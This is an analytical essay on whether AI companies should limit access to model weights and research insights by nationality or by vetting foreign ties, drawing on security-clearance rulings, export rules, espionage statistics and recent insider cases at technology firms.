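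Better investigation would also reduce the problem. Harris and Harris report that the US clearance process doesn't search foreign sources in their original languages and ignores much of the publicly available information. An investigator who read those sources might find Tomas's sister in an old local newspaper. But if the search found nothing, the company still wouldn't know whether he had a sister.

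### Too many people to screen

The senators also warned that the number of Chinese scientists could overwhelm the Energy Department's screeners. They wrote that as many as 3,200 Chinese nationals, not counting permanent residents, had received approval for access to the national laboratories in recent years. At the 2025 hearing, Cotton had said that about 8,000 of the laboratories' 40,000 foreign visitors in a year were Chinese or Russian scientists.

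An invented example shows why the number of people screened matters. Suppose ten of 8,000 visitors are working for a foreign state. A check catches eight of them, misses the other two, and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. That leaves about 408 people to investigate, of whom about 400 are innocent. If there are too few investigators, they will rush these cases and miss some of the eight as well.

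A ban on the whole group would solve this, but it would exclude 7,990 innocent people along with the ten spies. That might be worthwhile at a weapons laboratory. An AI company can avoid the problem in its most sensitive jobs by limiting how many of them it creates. If it has 40 candidates for weight custodian, the same check would wrongly flag about two, and investigators could spend weeks on each.

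So the shortage of screeners is mainly a reason to give fewer people dangerous access, which is a nationality-neutral measure. The argument for using nationality is stronger if a company must screen thousands of researchers in depth, because it then needs a quick way to decide whom to examine first.

### When a theft can't be undone

A company can't recover a copied model by firing the person who stole it, and insights are even easier to leak. Current and former researchers told Harris and Harris that some individual insights could let a rival train advanced models ten times more efficiently, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes.

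The brothers give a hypothetical example in which a stolen insight cuts the cost of training a model from $10 billion to $1 billion. A safeguard that made the theft one percentage point less likely would reduce the rival's expected savings by $90 million. Stakes this high justify spending more on security in general, which might include a nationality rule, smaller compartments or better monitoring. To choose among these, a company needs to know how much each one reduces the risk and what it costs.

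For an ordinary job, an employer should need evidence against someone before turning them away. For a job in which one mistake could have permanent consequences, it is reasonable to ask for evidence that the person is safe, and Tomas may be unable to provide any. But the company should apply that standard to everyone who wants the job. Mira can't prove that nobody will threaten her parents, and Dale would have to explain his debts.

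### What the advocates want

Most specific proposals for nationality limits concern government laboratories. Lee supported a provision that would have barred nationals of adversary states from the national laboratories unless the energy secretary found that the benefits outweighed the risks. The Senate Intelligence Committee had approved it 17 to 0, but it didn't become law. Paul Dabbar, who oversaw the laboratories in the first Trump administration, agreed that a ban should be the default, with waivers where necessary.

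Cotton's position seems to have broadened. At the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources hearing, he said he was not talking about naturalised citizens or permanent residents. The 2026 letter, however, presented Chinese citizens with permanent residence as part of the problem. It recommended a policy, quoted by The Washington Times, that would deny "Chinese nationals" access to any laboratory site, information or technology, with no exception for permanent residents. That policy would affect someone like Lena, the permanent resident with an apartment in X, whom his earlier position would have exempted.

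Anna Puglisi, a former US national counterintelligence officer for East Asia, accepted many of the same premises at the hearing. She said that China's laws make it harder for researchers to act independently and that its intimidation puts people in "untenable situations". But she opposed both "closing our doors" and ignoring the threat. She proposed a faster route for foreign researchers who agree to a set of security standards.

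Other people who warn about Chinese spying don't ask for nationality limits. The four former officials at the House Intelligence Committee's hearing in July 2026 wanted more counterintelligence work to protect AI companies. One of them, former national security adviser H.R. McMaster, described Chinese efforts to embed spies and other researchers in American firms. But Defense One doesn't report that any of the four called for restricting employees by nationality.

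Nor does Feith, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, his testimony to the same committee. He wants companies to focus on privileged access, conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity, and the government to help vet staff. His main example of an insider is Leon Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing more than 2,000 pages of confidential AI information while he was secretly building a business in China. Ding seems to have acted out of ambition, and a company could have caught him by checking for outside business interests.

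### The dispute over Anthropic's staff

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, made the argument about the AI company Anthropic. It had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026, while defending that decision in court, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued that Anthropic's employment of foreign nationals was a security risk.

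Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, replied that its personnel go through US security-clearance vetting. He also said that, to his knowledge, Anthropic was the only AI company whose cleared staff had built the models meant for classified systems, according to AIChief. His reply partly supports the case for restrictions, because he defended Anthropic's most sensitive government work by pointing to cleared staff, and foreign nationals can't get security clearances.

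A federal judge ruled the designation unlawful in August. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government still relied on only one factor unique to Anthropic, "trust", which it said it had lost because of the company's public criticism. The judge also noted that a defence agency had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The judge did not decide whether foreign staff make an AI company less secure. But the ruling is a reason to be wary of Michael's claim, because the judge found that the government had acted in retaliation and that its stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

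### A few jobs or the whole staff

A narrow rule might bar nationals of listed states from becoming custodians of model weights unless a named executive approved an exception and recorded the reasons. Tomas could still work at the company, train models and publish papers. Under a general bar on foreign persons, he would lose his job, and so would perhaps half of OpenAI's research team, if Katrina Mulligan's estimate is right.

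Together, the premises make a reasonable case for the narrow rule, which would affect few people and apply where a mistake is hardest to reverse. It would still miss Mira, so a company that adopted it for these reasons should also ask every candidate about relatives and property abroad. The citizenship rule would then mainly add protection against ties that a candidate had concealed or that nobody could check.

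Neutral controls, such as the SL5 design's dual authorization and isolated systems, are already strongest around the weights. If those controls work, excluding Tomas adds only a little. They protect insights much less well, so excluding people could make a bigger difference there. But a large share of the research staff know valuable insights, so a rule that protected all those insights would soon resemble a general bar.

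A company could try to avoid this by putting its most valuable insights in a small compartment and applying the nationality rule only there, much as RAND suggests for its highest level. It would have to recognise those insights before colleagues discussed them informally, and then keep them from other researchers whose work would benefit from them.

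## The case for judging people by ties and conduct

Much of the argument for nationality limits rests on facts about relatives, property and past residence. A company could ask employees about those facts directly and set each person's access based on the answers. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel proposed a way to do this in the online journal Just Security in July 2026. They oppose shutting foreign researchers out of American AI companies but accept that access to unreleased models creates real security and export-control risks.

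### Technology control plans

Defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have employed foreign staff under the deemed-export rule for decades, and they manage the risk with technology control plans. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. A good plan gives most employees the access they need and isolates the few cases that require a licence.

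An aircraft maker keeps its controlled technology in files, so it can log who opened which file. That isn't enough for an AI company, because an AI model can generate controlled information that nobody had stored. Khawam and Schnabel therefore want AI companies to log what employees type into internal models and what the models produce.

Their tiers of vetting depend on how much harm a person's access could do. The basic screening checks only immigration status and government lists of restricted parties. The middle tier is a review of foreign contacts for people who query unreleased models. It also applies to people who test whether those models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, because such a test can itself release controlled information. The top tier, for people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards, adds a detailed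 questionnaire and checks that continue after hiring.

These tiers depend on what a person can do with a model, so they protect weights better than insights. A researcher who knows why a training method works may never need access to the raw weights. She would probably fall into the middle tier because she queries unreleased models, even if a foreign state would value what she remembers more than anything she could copy.

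The plans also exist because of a rule about foreign persons. If a company vetted only the people that rule covers, it would ask Tomas about his relatives and never ask Mira, the US citizen whose parents live in X. To judge people by their ties, it has to ask everyone in a tier the same questions.

### The "substantive contacts" test

For the middle tier, Khawam and Schnabel borrow from section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US arms-export rules. The section covers foreign companies that receive American defence technology, such as a British manufacturer with Indian engineers, so it doesn't govern an AI company's staff in San Francisco.

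The official text, the eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, lets such a company share the technology with employees from third countries if it screens them for substantive contacts with restricted countries. Nationality alone doesn't bar an employee. Substantive contacts include travel to a restricted country, personal contacts and business ties there, a residence there, a salary from there and continued allegiance to it. Each employee must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company must keep the screening records for five years.

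The State Department adopted this approach partly because asking about nationality had caused legal problems abroad. According to Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011), the department's earlier rules had effectively made foreign firms collect employees' nationalities and countries of birth, which conflicted with human-rights, privacy and labour laws in some countries.

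Nationality still matters under the section. Employees who are citizens only of NATO or EU members, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland can qualify without a review of their contacts. An employee who has substantive contacts with people from a short list of countries, including China, is presumed to be a risk.

Whoever applies the test also needs some common sense. Mira's weekly call to her mother counts as continuing contact with a national of X, but so does sharing an office with Tomas. At a company that employs many Chinese nationals, a literal reading would flag almost everyone.

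### How the US government weighs relatives abroad

For the most sensitive jobs, Khawam and Schnabel suggest adapting the criteria for US security clearances. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (SEAD 4) has a guideline on foreign influence that explicitly covers coercion.

Contact with a relative abroad counts against an applicant if it creates a heightened risk of pressure. So do substantial property in a foreign country, living with someone who creates such a risk, and failing to disclose a foreign association. It counts in the applicant's favour if the contact is casual and infrequent, if the property is too minor to serve as leverage, or if she has such deep ties to the United States that officials can expect her to put its interests first. Promptly reporting foreign contacts or threats also helps. Officials weigh the whole person, but they must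 resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

For example, Harvey (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-01093*, refused a clearance to an engineer very like Mira. He was 44, had come from China as a student in 2006 and had become a US citizen in 2022. His wife and three daughters were also citizens, and his supervisor ranked him among the company's top employees. His parents still lived in China. His mother had worked at the front desk of a local hospital, and his father, a former clerk at a government agency, had suffered a stroke. The engineer spoke to them once or twice a week, mostly about health and family.

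The judge was concerned that Chinese officials could put pressure on the applicant through his parents, for example by stopping any pension or benefits they received. Nobody alleged that he would choose to help the Chinese government. Under earlier rulings, an applicant with relatives in a country hostile to the United States has a "very heavy burden" to show that they pose no risk. The parents were obscure, but the appeal board gives obscurity little weight.

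In the same decision, the judge dismissed the concern about his wife's parents, who were also Chinese citizens but had moved to the United States in 2024 and 2025 and lived with his wife and daughters. A citizenship rule would have treated both sets of parents alike, but the judge considered whether China could reach them.

People with relatives abroad can pass security vetting. Goldstein (2017), in *ISCR Case No. 15-00938*, accepted an applicant who had a brother, sisters and in-laws in Taiwan and was entitled to a $60 monthly pension there. A Department of Defense (2017) decision gave another applicant access to sensitive information despite ties to Afghanistan. But applicants face a much heavier burden when their relatives live in China, and an AI company worried about coercion will be thinking mainly of states like China.

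Khawam and Schnabel suggest the factors but don't say how heavy the burden of proof should be, which largely determines what their system would do. Two companies could both describe their approach as tie-based vetting and still treat Mira differently. One that copied the government's standard would probably keep her away from the weights however good her record was, while one that required specific evidence of danger would probably let her in.

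### Two rules for non-citizens

Tomas can't get a security clearance, however well he does under the foreign-influence guideline. The most he could receive is a Limited Access Authorization, which gives a non-citizen access for a single project. Executive Order 12968 reserves this for people who have special expertise and whose previous ten years investigators can examine. It also limits them to information that the US government would release to their own country.

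This combines individual vetting with a ceiling set by nationality. Washington would release very little to X, so Tomas would see very little, while a Canadian with the same skills could see much more. The expansion Harris and Harris want would therefore make little difference to citizens of hostile states unless the president also changed the ceiling.

Japan has a rule that depends much less on citizenship. Since May 2022, its trade ministry has required a licence for sharing sensitive technology with some people living in Japan, including Japanese citizens, if a foreign government or organisation has influence over them. The rule covers anyone who works under contract for a foreign government or company, gets at least a quarter of their income from a foreign government, or acts on a foreign government's instructions.

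A rule like this could catch a professor on a foreign state's payroll. It would do little about coercion by proxy, because having a vulnerable father involves no contract or income. The rule would apply to Mira only once she started taking instructions from X, and her employer would know about that only if she told them.

### The four employees again

Suppose all four employees apply to become custodians of the model weights. X is a hostile state on the relevant lists, and the company asks everyone the same questions.

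| | Substantive contacts test | Foreign-influence guideline | Limit on nationals of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mira | Flags her contact with her parents | Probably refuses her | Clears her |
| Tomas | Clears him, if his account is true | Finds little against him, but can't verify it | Refuses him |
| Lena | Flags the apartment, if it counts as a residence | Flags the apartment | Refuses her, unless it exempts permanent residents |
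| Dale | Clears him | Clears him, though a separate guideline covers his debts | Clears him |

Mira and Tomas get opposite results under the two kinds of rule. Only the clearance guidelines give the company a reason to look at Dale's debts, and under those guidelines a good-faith effort to repay them counts in his favor.

People can also change some ties faster than they can change citizenship. Lena could sell her apartment within months. Mira's parents could move to the United States, as the engineer's in-laws did, if X let them leave and the US government admitted them. Tomas might wait many years for an American passport, and getting one would not change what X could do to him through anyone he had left behind.

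The result for Tomas depends on the accuracy of his own account. If he has a sister in X whom he didn't disclose, tie-based vetting lets him through, while the citizenship rule would have stopped him, though for the wrong reason.

### Do ties just stand in for origin?

Critics of restrictions can object that asking about relatives in X is mostly a way of asking who comes from X, because immigrants usually have family where they grew up. Tomas is unusual among citizens of X in having nobody there. A rule based on ties would treat most of his compatriots the same way as a rule based on nationality.

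The two rules would differ more often for naturalised Americans, and the tie-based rule is harsher on them. The engineer would have passed every nationality rule in this debate. So would the naturalised citizen in *ISCR Case No. 24-02253* (Foreman, 2026), whom the judge turned down because of relatives in Iraq, even though he found that their living there was not disqualifying in itself. A survey cited by Khawam and Schnabel found that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China. Many of them probably still have parents there. A company that adopted the clearance standard for a large share of its research staff could therefore exclude more people from China than a ban on Chinese nationals would.

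Still, ties and ancestry differ. Dale has a surname from X and passes. One applicant before the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, the Pentagon body that hears clearance disputes, was a native-born American whose parents lived in Taiwan. In *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026), the office's appeal board took away a man's clearance because of his wife's family in China, though he spoke no Chinese and had little contact with her parents. The board presumed that he cared about them because he cared about her.

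In the same case, the man's wife cut her video calls to her parents from every week or two to about once a month because she feared that he would lose his job. The board gave the change little weight, reasoning that she had called less often to help his application and that her relationship with her parents was the same. This makes sense as a judgment about risk, because a daughter who calls less often may love her parents just as much. But a similar test at a company might lead researchers to avoid their families without making anyone safer.

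Refusing someone also creates security risks. The Federation of American Scientists argues that when the government denies researchers federal grants over their affiliations, they keep their ideas and have a new reason to look for money elsewhere, possibly from an adversary. An AI researcher who loses a project because of her parents also keeps her ideas.

### Hidden ties and new ones

Advocates of nationality limits also object that people can hide their ties. SEAD 4 acknowledges that the process depends on applicants providing relevant information about themselves. Lying counts heavily against applicants only if someone discovers it.

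The government could help by searching records that companies can't see. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. It listed "assisting with personnel vetting" as one possible activity. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep any sensitive counterintelligence information and give the company only a recommendation. This would also ease a problem with California's screening law, which can entitle candidates to a copy of an outside investigator's report.

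It isn't clear how much vetting help companies have received. In December, after the deadline, the National Security Agency said it was working with AI companies against foreign spies who target their "models, research, and people". But the statement quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) didn't mention vetting. Companies are also building their own expertise, partly by hiring from US intelligence agencies (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*).

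Government reviewers may have little time to spare. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that the Pentagon turned to AI to check professors' ties to China after a watchdog criticised its understaffing. Experts warned that the software's confusion about research partnerships could mask real espionage unless humans made the final decision.

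A secret recommendation would also be hard to challenge. The engineer who lost his case at least had a lawyer, a hearing, 15 exhibits of his own and a written decision explaining why he lost. An AI researcher might hear only that the government had advised against her. If the records had confused her with someone with the same name, she would have no way to point this out.

Other ties form after a company hires someone. People marry, fall into debt and inherit property. The engineer owned nothing in China, but he expected to inherit his parents' apartment there, which he valued at $100,000 to $150,000. A check that was accurate when he was hired could be wrong a few years later, which is why Khawam and Schnabel want vetting to continue in the most sensitive jobs.

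### Exposure and coercion

Even perfect vetting would mostly measure exposure to coercion. It could establish that X can threaten Mira's parents, but that would be true from the day she joins, even if X never called. Clearance judges acknowledge this. The appeal board wrote that the conduct and character of the man with Chinese in-laws were "not an issue in this case". A company would therefore be mistaken to treat a flag as a sign of wrongdoing.

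Continuous review can reveal changes in exposure, but its automated checks are much better at finding people who might sell secrets than people whom a state is threatening. Dale's missed payments would appear in his credit record, and so might unexplained wealth if somebody had started to pay him. If the police in X visited Mira's father, the visit would leave no trace in any American database, and Mira herself might not know, since parents sometimes hide such visits from their children.

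Regular conversations might do better. A security officer who asks Mira twice a year whether anyone has approached her family gives her an easy chance to say yes. The clearance system gives her credit for reporting threats, but it may also refuse her a clearance because someone could threaten her parents.

SEAD 4 lets officials approve a person with an exception if specific measures would manage the risk. An AI company could do the same for Mira by letting her work with the weights only alongside a custodian who has no ties to X, giving her a named person to call at any hour, and agreeing in advance what it would do if somebody detained her father. It could not make these arrangements if she had learned to keep quiet about him.

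## Whether nationality predicts who will be coerced

Limiting nationals of a particular country makes sense as a defence against coercion only if they are more likely than their colleagues to hand over secrets under pressure. Nobody has published figures on whether this is true at AI companies. The closest evidence is a database of Americans caught spying and a few recent cases at technology companies. Most of the people in both seem to have volunteered or accepted an offer.

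### Americans who spied

The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US Defense Department research unit, has collected public information on American spies for decades. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017) compares 209 of them by when they started spying. Courts convicted most of them, and the rest include people who defected or died before trial.

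| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Naturalised citizens | 15 | 12 | 23 |
| Money as the only or main motive | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties as the only or main motive | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Coercion as the only or main motive | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coercion as any part of the motive | 7 | 2 | 2 |

"Divided loyalties" means that the person put another country or cause ahead of the United States.

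Coercion played some part in 11 of the 209 cases. It was the main motive for five people, all of whom began spying before 1980. Herbig explains that the two most common threats had been to harm relatives in communist Eastern Europe and to expose someone as gay. Eastern Europe's borders opened after 1989, and the threat of exposure became much weaker as American attitudes toward homosexuality changed.

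If coercion by proxy became rarer because the states that practised it lost power over the relatives, the decline is less reassuring about China, which still has that power. But China and Cuba could both reach relatives throughout the years after 1990. Herbig's most recent group includes people who spied for each of them, and none had coercion as a main motive.

The group of 67 people is also small. If coercion were the main motive of 4.4 percent of all recent spies, a random sample of 67 would still contain no such case about one time in twenty, and these 67 are not a random sample.

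Many of the 209 volunteered, so they were probably not pressured into spying. Two thirds of American spies since 1990 had volunteered, according to an earlier PERSEREC study summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2008). Herbig's later figure is 60 percent.

Foreign birth predicts espionage in these data. Naturalised citizens made up about a third of the people who began spying after 1990, but only about 8 percent of adult US citizens in 2010. This implies that they spied at roughly six times the rate of native-born citizens. The comparison is crude, because most adults have no access to anything worth stealing and investigators may look harder at immigrants, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

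The gap seems to come from sympathy more than fear. Divided loyalties were among the motives of 17 of the 23 naturalised spies in the recent group and 13 of the 44 native-born ones. An employer might reasonably worry about both sympathy and fear, but a threatened engineer needs different safeguards from a sympathetic one.

All 209 spies in PERSEREC's count were US citizens, so a bar on foreign persons would not have stopped any of them. This is not evidence against such a bar, because PERSEREC excludes foreigners by design. For example, it omits Yu Xin Kang, a Chinese intelligence officer who carried documents to Beijing for one of the spies.

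Vetting based on foreign ties would have given investigators more to ask about. In the recent group, 31 of the 67 spies had foreign relatives: 22 of the 23 who were naturalised and nine of the 44 who were native-born. But nobody knows how many of their loyal colleagues also had relatives abroad, so these figures don't show how well asking about relatives separates spies from everyone else.

### The people missing from the figures

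PERSEREC can count only spies who were caught. Marta Velazquez, who recruited Ana Montes for Cuba, had been a Cuban agent for about 30 years before the case against her became public in 2013. Some of Herbig's 209 spies exposed themselves by offering secrets for sale, which a coerced person has no reason to do.

The count also leaves out people who refused. If a man calls Mira, the US citizen with parents in X, and she hangs up, reports him or quietly resigns, she will never appear in a study of convicted spies. But a company would need to know about cases like hers to estimate how often X tries to coerce people. Companies may also never report some cases. Military investigators say they help firms guard against foreign spies, but some executives complain that this help is often one-sided, according to *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta,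 2026). Firms that expect little in return have less reason to share what they find.

Motives are harder to establish than convictions. Herbig's coders worked from press reports, court papers and books, and she warns that spies often justify themselves after their arrest. A defendant whom a foreign state had threatened would have good reason to say so at sentencing, because it might reduce his punishment, but also good reason to keep quiet if his parents were still within that state's reach.

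The database mostly concerns government secrets, which is an even larger problem for AI companies. Herbig classifies 186 of the 209 cases as wholly or partly classic espionage, which usually means passing national security information to a foreign government, and only one as economic espionage.

More relevant evidence comes from studies of people charged under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which made stealing trade secrets a federal crime. In *Prosecuting Chinese "Spies"* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Chongseh Kim found that the share of defendants with Chinese heritage rose from 17 percent before 2009 to 52 percent afterwards. He inferred heritage from names, which would put a Chinese citizen and a fourth-generation American in the same group, so his study can't show whether citizenship predicts anything.

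His figures also count charges, which depend on where investigators look as well as on who steals. Later figures would be even harder to interpret, because from 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors to look for cases linked to China, under its China Initiative. And a charge of stealing trade secrets doesn't show whether anyone threatened the defendant.

### Recent cases at technology companies

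The closest case to this debate is that of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025. On September 30, 2026, during a sweep by a specialist team, OpenAI's staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to take part in meetings there, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* that five days after the discovery, he allegedly got into the room again and looked behind the television.

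Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family messaged the OpenAI employee throughout 2025 and 2026 and wanted him to join an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. In May the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he agreed. But he said he wouldn't leave OpenAI until his stock vested, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). The messages contain an offer but no threat, and he doesn't sound frightened if he was willing to wait for his stock. His wife and infant son have since flown to Saudi Arabia, so the government there could now put pressure on him through them, but that can't explain why a recorder was planted in September.

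Alfozan is charged with one count of intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. In late October investigators were still considering an economic espionage charge, according to EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026). Combs (2026) reported in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* that he was out on bond by November 25 and that his lawyer was looking forward to defending the case. OpenAI has found no sign that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

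Saudi Arabia obtained information from two Twitter employees. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen who managed partnerships with media figures in the Middle East, accepted a luxury watch and at least $200,000. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as a Saudi agent. Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer, looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts. He flew to Saudi Arabia in December 2015 after Twitter confronted him, and US prosecutors charged him in 2019. Abouammo's motive was plainly money. Alzabarah's is less certain because he has never stood trial, but the public allegations describe rewards. A ban on Saudi staff would still have left the operation with a paid American inside the company.

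Leon (Linwei) Ding, the former Google engineer with a secret business in China, is a Chinese national. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, and the prosecution's case did not depend on any threat. He copied text from Google's files into a notes application, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he would seem to be at work.

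The Palantir case differs from the others because the alleged spy wasn't an employee. Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian recruited over Telegram, entered the United States illegally from Mexico. Prosecutors say he photographed employees' laptop screens in cafés near the company's Palo Alto offices, compiled dossiers on employees and their families, and followed one woman by car for nearly 30 miles until she found a police patrol (Martin, 2026, *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*). A grand jury has indicted him for stalking and acting as a Russian agent. A US official said Russia had targeted the staff because of Palantir's help to Ukraine (The Moscow Times, 2026, *U.S. Indicts Russian National for Stalking Palantir Employees as ‘Foreign Agent’*).

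This case comes closest to coercion of all of them, and it has nothing to do with the employees' nationality. Russia allegedly sent a man to California, where he could follow an employee whether or not she had a relative in Russia. The public account doesn't say that he demanded secrets from anyone. But a state that collects details about employees' families could later use them to make threats, and only measures that cover all staff would help the people whose details it has collected.

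Jensen Huang, the Nvidia chief executive under scrutiny, is an American citizen born in Taiwan. *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows* (Gooding, 2026) reports that he had an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, and that US intelligence officials had flagged her as a potential Chinese spy. According to the article, his testimony to Congress suggested that he knew little about the possible security problem. In December prosecutors charged three other people with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia technology to China, partly on Megaspeed's behalf. Those charges concern exports, and Gooding describes no threat against anyone at Nvidia.

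The table compares how four kinds of rule might have worked on the five employees, assuming the allegations against Alfozan and Alzabarah are true. "Listed states" means adversaries such as China and Russia.

| | Limit on nationals of listed states | Bar on all foreign persons | Tie-based vetting | Same controls for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan | Misses him, because Saudi Arabia is a US partner | Stops him, unless he is a permanent resident | Flags his royal contact, if he discloses it | A sweep found the recorder, but he still got into the room |
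| Abouammo | Misses him | Misses him | Could flag the payments | Could limit which accounts he can look up |
| Alzabarah | Misses him | Stops him, unless he was a permanent resident | Could flag his Saudi contacts | Could limit which accounts he can look up |
| Ding | Stops him, unless it exempts permanent residents | Stops him, unless he was a permanent resident | Flags his outside business, if checks continue | Could detect the uploads and the borrowed badge |
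| Huang | Misses him | Misses him | Flags the affair, if he discloses it | Could require executives to disclose affairs with customers' staff |

A bar on foreign persons might have stopped three of the five, while the narrower rule might have stopped only Ding. But there is no public evidence of coercion in any of the five, so the bar would have worked against recruitment and ambition.

Five well-known cases can't show how common coercion is. They became public because somebody found a device, a payment, a file or an affair. Secrets that people pass on from memory leave no such evidence.

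### An invented company

This invented example shows what a nationality rule could achieve if nationality did predict coercion. Suppose an AI company has 3,000 employees, including 300 nationals of X. Each year, X succeeds in coercing 1 in 300 of these nationals and 1 in 3,000 of the other staff. The company can then expect 1.0 case a year among the 300 nationals and 0.9 among the other 2,700 employees.

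Excluding X's nationals would remove 1.0 of the 1.9 expected cases, or 53 percent. It would also shut out 299 people whom X would not have coerced that year. If X replaced half of the lost cases by coercing other employees, the reduction would fall to 26 percent.

Nationals of X carry ten times the ordinary risk in this example, and the result depends heavily on that ratio:

| Risk for nationals of X, compared with other staff | Expected cases among the 300 | Reduction, if X coerces nobody else instead | Reduction, if half the cases reappear |
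|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.1 | 10% | 5% |
| Twice as high | 0.2 | 18% | 9% |
| Ten times as high | 1.0 | 53% | 26% |
| Fifty times as high | 5.0 | 85% | 42% |

PERSEREC's data don't show how coercion rates differ between foreign nationals and citizens. The sixfold difference between naturalised and native-born Americans covers all espionage, not just coerced espionage, and both groups are citizens.

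Counting only one year may overstate how harsh the rule is. If the same 300 people would have stayed for ten years at the same risk, excluding them would prevent about ten cases, and the number of people shut out for each case prevented would fall from 299 to about 29. But the company also has to fill those 300 jobs, and if the new employees carry the ordinary risk, they add 0.1 expected cases a year, which lowers the reduction from 53 percent to 47 percent.

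The 2,700 other employees don't all face the same risk. Suppose 150 of them are naturalised Americans like Mira, with parents in X and the same 1-in-300 risk as X's nationals. Those 150 would account for 0.5 of the 0.9 cases outside the excluded group. A rule that restricted them along with X's nationals would remove 79 percent of the total risk. If some of the nationals, like Tomas, had nobody left in X, the company could probably let them stay at little extra risk. This is the best statistical argument for looking at ties instead of passports, although it assumes that people disclose their ties truthfully.

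### When the state chooses someone else

The assumption that half the cases reappear is also invented. Cases can reappear because an intelligence service that loses one target can look for another, and the share that actually reappears matters as much as the risk ratio.

How easily X finds another target depends on who else has the secret. If 200 researchers know a valuable training method and X needs only one of them, excluding X's nationals may hardly help, because X can turn to Mira, whose parents it can already reach. If only six people can move the model weights and none has family or property in X, X can't coerce any of them by proxy. It would have to try money, romance or hacking, which may cost more and carry a greater risk of exposure. A nationality rule is therefore likely to prevent the most theft when it covers a small group with access that few others have.

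X could also send an infiltrator who appears to come from elsewhere, and a nationality rule gives that person a reason to claim another nationality. According to Constantin, Anthropic warned investors that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities and that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join.

A company might use nationality more lightly, to decide whom to check most often. William Press, a computational scientist, studied a similar problem in *Strong Profiling Is Not Mathematically Optimal for Discovering Rare Malfeasors* (2009). He imagined screeners who look for a rare offender in a crowd by picking people at random, as at an airport, and keep no record of whom they have already checked.

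If each check has probability *qᵢ* of falling on person *i*, the screeners need 1/*qᵢ* checks on average to reach that person. If *pᵢ* is the probability that person *i* is the offender, the expected number of checks needed to reach the offender is the sum of *pᵢ*/*qᵢ* over everyone in the crowd, which the screeners want to minimize.

In the invented company, the expected number of checks is 3,000 if screeners check all 3,000 employees equally often. It is also 3,000 if they check people in proportion to their risk, because they waste so many checks on the same innocent nationals of X. The expected number is smallest when *qᵢ* is proportional to the square root of *pᵢ*. Screeners should then check nationals of X, who carry ten times the risk, about 3.2 times as often as other employees, which lowers the expected number to about 2,340.

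A company can screen people more efficiently than an airport because it keeps records of whom it has checked. If checking a coerced employee always revealed the coercion, the company should start with the riskiest people and never check anyone twice. It would then need about 860 checks on average, compared with 1,500 in random order. But X can threaten an employee the day after her interview, so the company would have to keep checking and could not safely skip people it had already checked.

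Press's calculation assumes that the offender doesn't react to the screening, but a state can. If checks are proportional to risk, 53 of every 100 fall on X's nationals, which gives X a strong reason to approach somebody else. Under the square-root rule, only 26 do, so other staff are less exposed. Keeping some checks random also prevents X from finding a type of employee who is never checked. None of this helps if the checks can't detect coercion.

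### Telling coercion from recruitment

Coercion and recruitment can look the same from outside. In both, an official contacts an engineer and the engineer copies a file, and the only difference may be an unrecorded threat to his family. The published cases therefore can't rule out hidden coercion, but they contain no positive evidence of it.

Supporters of nationality limits can reply that the motive doesn't matter, because the company loses the secret either way. That is reasonable, and the PERSEREC figures on foreign birth give it some support. But the argument is about loyalty as much as leverage, and people who make it should say so. It also applies to naturalised citizens, whom a citizenship rule doesn't cover, and it gives a company reason to worry about Dale's debts.

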